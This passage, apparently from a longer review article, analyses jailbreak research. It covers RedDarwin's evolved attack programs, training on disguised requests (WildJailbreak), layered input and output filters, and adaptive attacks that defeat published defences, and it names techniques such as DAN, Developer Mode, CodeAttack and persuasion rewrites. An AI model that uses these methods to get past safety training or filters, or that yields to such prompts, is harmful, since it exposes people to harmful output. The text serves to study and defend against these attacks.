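Revision improved 44 of the 47 original methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8 to 47.3 percent. GPTFuzzer rose from 2 to 35.5 percent. Three methods got worse, including AutoDAN-Turbo, which fell from 13.5 to 2.5 percent.

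These averages include the failures, but results differed greatly between target models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, the average rose only from about 5 to 13 percent, and five of the 47 revised methods accounted for almost two-thirds of the successes.

On average, the 15 combinations had success rates 10.7 points higher than their better parent, and 13 of them beat it. The results were more striking on GPT-5.6 Luna, where ten of the combinations had parents that each succeeded on at most 12 percent of requests. Three of the ten succeeded on no more than 8 percent, but the other seven succeeded on between 54 and 100 percent. Trying two such parents separately could have covered at most 24 percent of requests, so these seven combinations succeeded on many requests where both parents failed.

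Recombination may not explain all of the improvement, though. The agent kept refining each combination, using the same requests and target models, while the parent it was compared with was not refined further. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues revised four methods four times each, and three of them improved beyond their first revised version without any crossover. A fair test would refine the better parent as much as the combination.

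Discoveries did about as well as combinations, averaging 83.2 percent compared with 84.0 percent. A capable agent that has studied earlier attempts apparently does not need to start from two particular parents.

### The effect of testing only the best

Ma and colleagues then tested the programs with the highest scores so far on 50 new requests. These were five original methods, five revisions, three combinations and three discoveries. The table gives average success rates in percent. The new models are GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3.

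| Programs | Original requests | New requests, same models | New requests, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best original methods | 50 | 39 | 38 |
| Eleven best evolved programs | 92 | 85 | 65 |

Picking the top scorers also picks some that were lucky, so we should expect lower scores on new requests, which may also have been harder. The difference between models is more informative. The original methods did as well on the new models as on the old ones, while the evolved programs dropped by 20 points. Their lead shrank from 46 points to 27, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the models they had evolved on.

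The 65 percent figure is also a poor guide to how a typical evolved program performs. It covers only the best 11 of 72, and the average revision succeeded less than half the time even on the original requests.

Choosing the best programs also complicates comparisons between the three ways of making them. Selection was strictest for revisions (five of 47 chosen) and most lenient for discoveries (three of ten). On the new models, the combinations averaged 72 percent, the revisions 66 and the discoveries 55. Combinations may carry over to new models somewhat better, particularly as they beat the more strictly selected revisions, but three programs are very few to judge by.

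### Ten queries per request

In a final test, a coding agent could use any of the programs, alter them and write new code. It could send the target model ten queries for each of the 50 new requests. It succeeded on 100 percent of the requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. RedDarwin had not evolved on any of these models, but it had evolved on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is closely related to Sol, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped.

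Timm and colleagues, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 stacked prompts. The two results are compatible because a universal prompt has to work unchanged on most questions in a field, whereas RedDarwin's agent could write a different prompt for every request and learn from each refusal.

The judge probably made the results look somewhat better than they were. Two people checked its verdicts on 100 answers. One considered five of the accepted answers failures and the other considered three failures, which is between 5 and 9 percent of the failed answers. With ten attempts per request, random errors at that rate would wrongly credit about half of all requests with at least one success. The actual effect should be much smaller, because errors are more likely for borderline answers than for flat refusals.

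Judging errors also can't explain why RedDarwin did so much better than other programs with the same judge. On Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it succeeded more often with one query than AutoDAN-Turbo or either of the other two programs did with ten. But the comparison leaves out RedDarwin's earlier work to develop each program, which took an average of 156 requests to language models and about seven hours.

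Ma and colleagues tested what the evolved programs contributed by giving the agent different sets of programs on 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within ten queries, the agent succeeded on 25 percent of the requests without any programs, 50 percent with the original 47 methods, and 75 percent when the evolved programs were added. The sample is small, so each increase represents five requests. A different agent gained less, rising from 30 to 50 percent with the full set.

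### How the programs changed

Ma and colleagues also examined the version histories of the 65 programs that RedDarwin kept. They identified 168 changes that coincided with a measured improvement, and 142 of these survived into the final versions. Forty-seven of the final programs contained more than one such change.

The first lasting improvement usually changed how a program presented the request or what kind of task the request appeared to be. Later improvements more often changed the form of the answer, the search procedure or how the parts fitted together. One would expect this gradual accumulation from a search that keeps what works. But the histories cover only programs that survived, so they cannot show how often similar changes failed.

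The researchers then broke the programs down into 364 mechanisms. Only 24 occurred in more than one program, yet 53 of the 65 programs shared at least one mechanism with a program made in a different way, as when a revision shared one with a combination. Programs with the most widely shared mechanisms were not consistently the most successful. Ma and colleagues conclude that success depends on how mechanisms work together rather than on a few individually powerful ones.

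The results on GPT-5.6 Luna support this conclusion better than the count of mechanisms does, because nobody removed the mechanisms one at a time to see which ones mattered. Shared mechanisms are also weak evidence of inheritance here. The same agent wrote all the new programs, so two programs may share a mechanism simply because the agent tends to write that way.

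## Whether training on known techniques protects against new combinations

If most new jailbreak prompts recombine existing techniques, a company might not have to respond to each one separately. It could train its model on many combinations of known techniques, and the model might then refuse combinations that nobody has tried yet. Such training should work less well against prompts that use a new technique, so how well it works is also evidence of how new the prompts are.

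### Training on disguised requests

The researchers behind *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used WildTeaming, their program for combining techniques from chat logs, to build a set of training examples called WildJailbreak. It contains about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers, in four groups:

- Plain harmful: 50,050 direct requests, each with a refusal.
- Plain harmless: 50,050 requests that only sound harmful or touch on sensitive subjects, each with a helpful answer.
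- Disguised harmful: 82,728 harmful requests rewritten with two to seven techniques, each with a refusal.
- Disguised harmless: 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, each with a helpful answer.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a mix of 50,000 examples from each group and 300,000 ordinary ones. They trained other copies on only some of the groups. The table gives the results in percent. The human-written templates come from the archive that Shen and colleagues built.

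| Safety examples used | Plain harmful requests answered | Human-written templates answered | New disguised requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training the model to refuse plain requests gave it little protection against disguised ones. Training on disguised requests did protect it against them, but it still answered a fifth of the plain ones, so it needed training on both.

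The new disguised requests are close to a pure test of new combinations, because the same program wrote them from the same stock of techniques. The model trained on all four groups refused only 4 of 250 disguised harmless prompts, which share the program's style, so it was probably not refusing requests for their style alone. When trained without any harmless examples, the model refused 136 of the 250. Needless refusals of plain requests hardly changed, at 8.8 percent with all four groups and 8.4 percent with no safety examples.

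The training protected less well against the human-written templates, and the model still answered 14.0 percent of them. Even these templates were not entirely new, since the chat logs that WildTeaming drew on contain copies of DAN and similar prompts.

The researchers also varied the amount of safety data, this time mixing it with 150,000 ordinary examples. Just 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to exceed 95 percent on a score that averages how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The researchers did not vary the number of techniques separately, so the experiment can't show whether the model benefited from more examples or from a wider range of techniques.

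### Old parts in new attacks

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), which Ma and colleagues cite for breaking jailbreaks into reusable parts, is the most direct test of whether new attacks are recombinations. It extracted techniques from 32 papers published over two years, condensed them into a dictionary of basic parts, and tested how well parts from earlier attacks described later ones. A few old parts could describe most of a new attack, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more techniques.

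This supports the idea of recombination, but describing an attack is easier than predicting it. A part as broad as "presents the request as something else" would fit almost any jailbreak, including a very original one. Language models also readily identify techniques in text, and GPT-4 did so even in ordinary safety-training data.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, models trained on varied combinations of known techniques became more resistant to attacks left out of training, including some that extend over several messages, and they still rarely refused harmless requests. Covering more techniques helped in a way that adding more examples alone did not. However, the test used existing attacks, none of which were designed to defeat a model trained this way.

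A simpler way to test protection against new jailbreaks is to leave one type out of training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* with a detector, a small language model trained to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. Most of their prompts came from the same archive by Shen and colleagues. The detector caught 92 to 100 percent of the unseen type, depending on which type was left out, compared with 98 percent when it was trained on every type. It did worst on appeals to ethics, which were the least similar to the rest.

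These figures probably overstate how well the detector identifies new jailbreak prompts. Many prompts belong to several types, and prompts in the same family share whole passages, so a "new" role-play prompt may contain text much like the detector's training data. Leaving entire prompt families out of training would be a stricter test.

Good results on unseen attacks also don't prove that a model has learned the parts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the components that a language model uses to relate words to one another. When its harmful training examples were all plain requests, the defence rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average. Adding human-written templates and GCG's gibberish suffixes to the training examples raised this only to 96.6 percent. Plain examples had helped the WildJailbreak model much less, so the training method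 evidently matters as well as the examples.

### Familiar personas and layered filters

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences under the same conditions. The defences all filter or modify messages to a finished model, or filter its answers, and none involves training. But Luo and Han first ran the attacks on models without these defences, which shows how well the companies' own safety training handled familiar techniques.

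Attacks of the same kind had the same number of attempts at each of 100 questions, and a question counted as answered if at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives the percentage of questions answered, with the number of attempts in brackets. CodeAttack presents a request as a programming task, and SequentialBreak places it within a series of other tasks.

| Attack | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
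|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question (5) | 58 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| DAN (5) | 95 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer Mode (5) | 99 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| AIM (5) | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain question (36) | 94 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| CodeAttack (36) | 99 | 100 | 97 | 24 |
| SequentialBreak (36) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Plain question (80) | 98 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| GPTFuzzer (80) | 73 | 69 | 34 | 1 |

The forum personas were very effective on Vicuna, but on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 they did worse than the plain question. Luo and Han suspect that the companies had trained these models against fixed personas. If so, the training did not carry over to templates that disguise the request, which still worked on nearly every question with GPT-4o. (Both models are now old themselves.)

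GPTFuzzer starts from forum templates much like these, and its altered copies got GPT-4o to answer 34 questions. GPTFuzzer had more attempts than the personas, but asking the plain question 80 times yielded only 11 answers. The old templates apparently still contained useful material after they had stopped working in their original form, as in the paraphrase test on GPT-3.5. The newer language model that Luo and Han used to rewrite the templates may explain some of the improvement.

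They then tested the defences separately and together on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using five of the strongest attacks. One filter for incoming messages reduced the attacks' success rates by an average of 54 percent, another by 70 percent, and the two together by 82 percent. If the filters made their mistakes independently, the combined reduction would be about 86 percent (1 − 0.46 × 0.30), so they seem to miss some of the same attacks.

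The most secure combination of defenses that Luo and Han recommend adds a reminder to behave responsibly and three filters for the answers. It reduced jailbreak success rates by 97.4 percent, but also lowered a measure of the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2 percent. On two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it reduced success rates by 100 and 96.3 percent, respectively, but rejected about 8 percent of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones.

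Most of the questions in this last test were new, but the attacks were the same five. Luo and Han had chosen them because they succeeded on undefended models, and did not adapt them to the filters. The result shows that layered filters stop these five attacks, but the test didn't measure how well the filters would stop someone who keeps changing a prompt until it gets through.

### A finite stock and a persistent attacker

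A defender does not have to train a model on every combination of known techniques. A limited stock of techniques can produce trillions of combinations, far more than anyone could train on, but the WildJailbreak model refused nearly all new ones after training on only 50,000 disguised harmful prompts.

The few that succeed are a problem if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each random combination has a 1.7 percent chance of working on a given question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 works is

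1 − 0.983^100 = 82 percent

The real chance would be lower if a few questions accounted for most of the successes. A search program can also do better than random choice, and RedDarwin has found new attack methods as well as recombined old ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what such persistence does to published defences. They broke 12 of them, most with success rates above 90 percent, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Three of the 12 relied on training against existing attacks:

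- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench question against an attacking model that learned from its successes.
- MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had allowed 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks to succeed. A genetic algorithm in which a language model proposed the mutations succeeded 96 percent of the time.
- StruQ, also for prompt injection, failed in every case they tested.

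The experimenters assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so these rates don't indicate how easily an ordinary forum user would succeed. They do show that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence can withstand a search directed at it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind. On one small model, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from 21.7 to 41.8 percent when the attacker could revise its prompts. The paper attributes this partly to training examples that cover too few strategies.

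### Training in rounds

The obvious response is to let the attacker keep searching during training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, did this with a model already trained with Circuit Breakers. They used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten jailbreak papers and gave these to an attacking model, which revised them after each failure and trained on its successes. They then trained the defending model to refuse the prompts that had worked, and repeated the cycle.

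The attacker had eight attempts at each of 100 questions that were not used in training. It succeeded on 73 percent of them before the defender's first round of training and 4 percent afterwards. Further practice raised the attacker's success rate to 9 percent, and the defender's second round of training reduced it to 7 percent.

The attacker's strategies changed too. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful ones in the first round but less than 5 percent in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the main strategies. Training the defender had changed which techniques were fit. One of the new strategies closely resembled a multi-turn attack that was not in the ten papers, though the attacking model may have learned it from another source.

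Wang and colleagues also tested the defender on attacks from outside the ten papers. It already resisted most of them. The exception was an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix. Its success rate fell from 100 to 96 percent after one round and to 38 percent after two. The initial 100 percent is doubtful because it came from a rule-based judge, while a language model classified most of those attacks as failures.

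*DARWIN* (2026) describes a different attacker, a program that keeps a growing pool of strategies. This program succeeded more than 92 percent of the time against the defenders that Wang and colleagues had released. The earlier 7 percent therefore reflected resistance to the attacker the model had trained with, and much of that resistance did not extend to a new one.

Training against a changing attacker still seems better than training against a fixed one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a further 17 percent improvement in robustness from letting the attacker and defender learn together. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), Llama 2 trained on prompts found by the search program Rainbow Teaming. When the program attacked the model again, it succeeded much less often. This is a better test than repeating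 the old prompts because the program could write new ones, but the training prompts and the later attacks came from the same program.

### Old techniques in new wording

Tests on recent models suggest that companies have largely defended against fixed templates, but not against the ideas behind them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. He counted a success only if at least four of five language models judged the answer harmful. The table gives the success rates in percent.

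| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Tree search with feedback | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

The fixed attacks included DAN-style role-play, ciphers and requests split into pieces. For the persuasion attacks, a language model rewrote each request using appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical cases, without seeing the target's responses. These techniques are old, but they worked far more often when they were worded for the particular request.

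In the tree search, a language model wrote several versions of a prompt, dropped the weak ones and developed the others for up to three steps. About half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, which means that much of its advantage over the fixed templates did not depend on a long search.

Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and considers the exact ratio uncertain, but he thinks the decline in resistance is real. A newer model can apparently be less protected than its predecessor against techniques that have been public for years.
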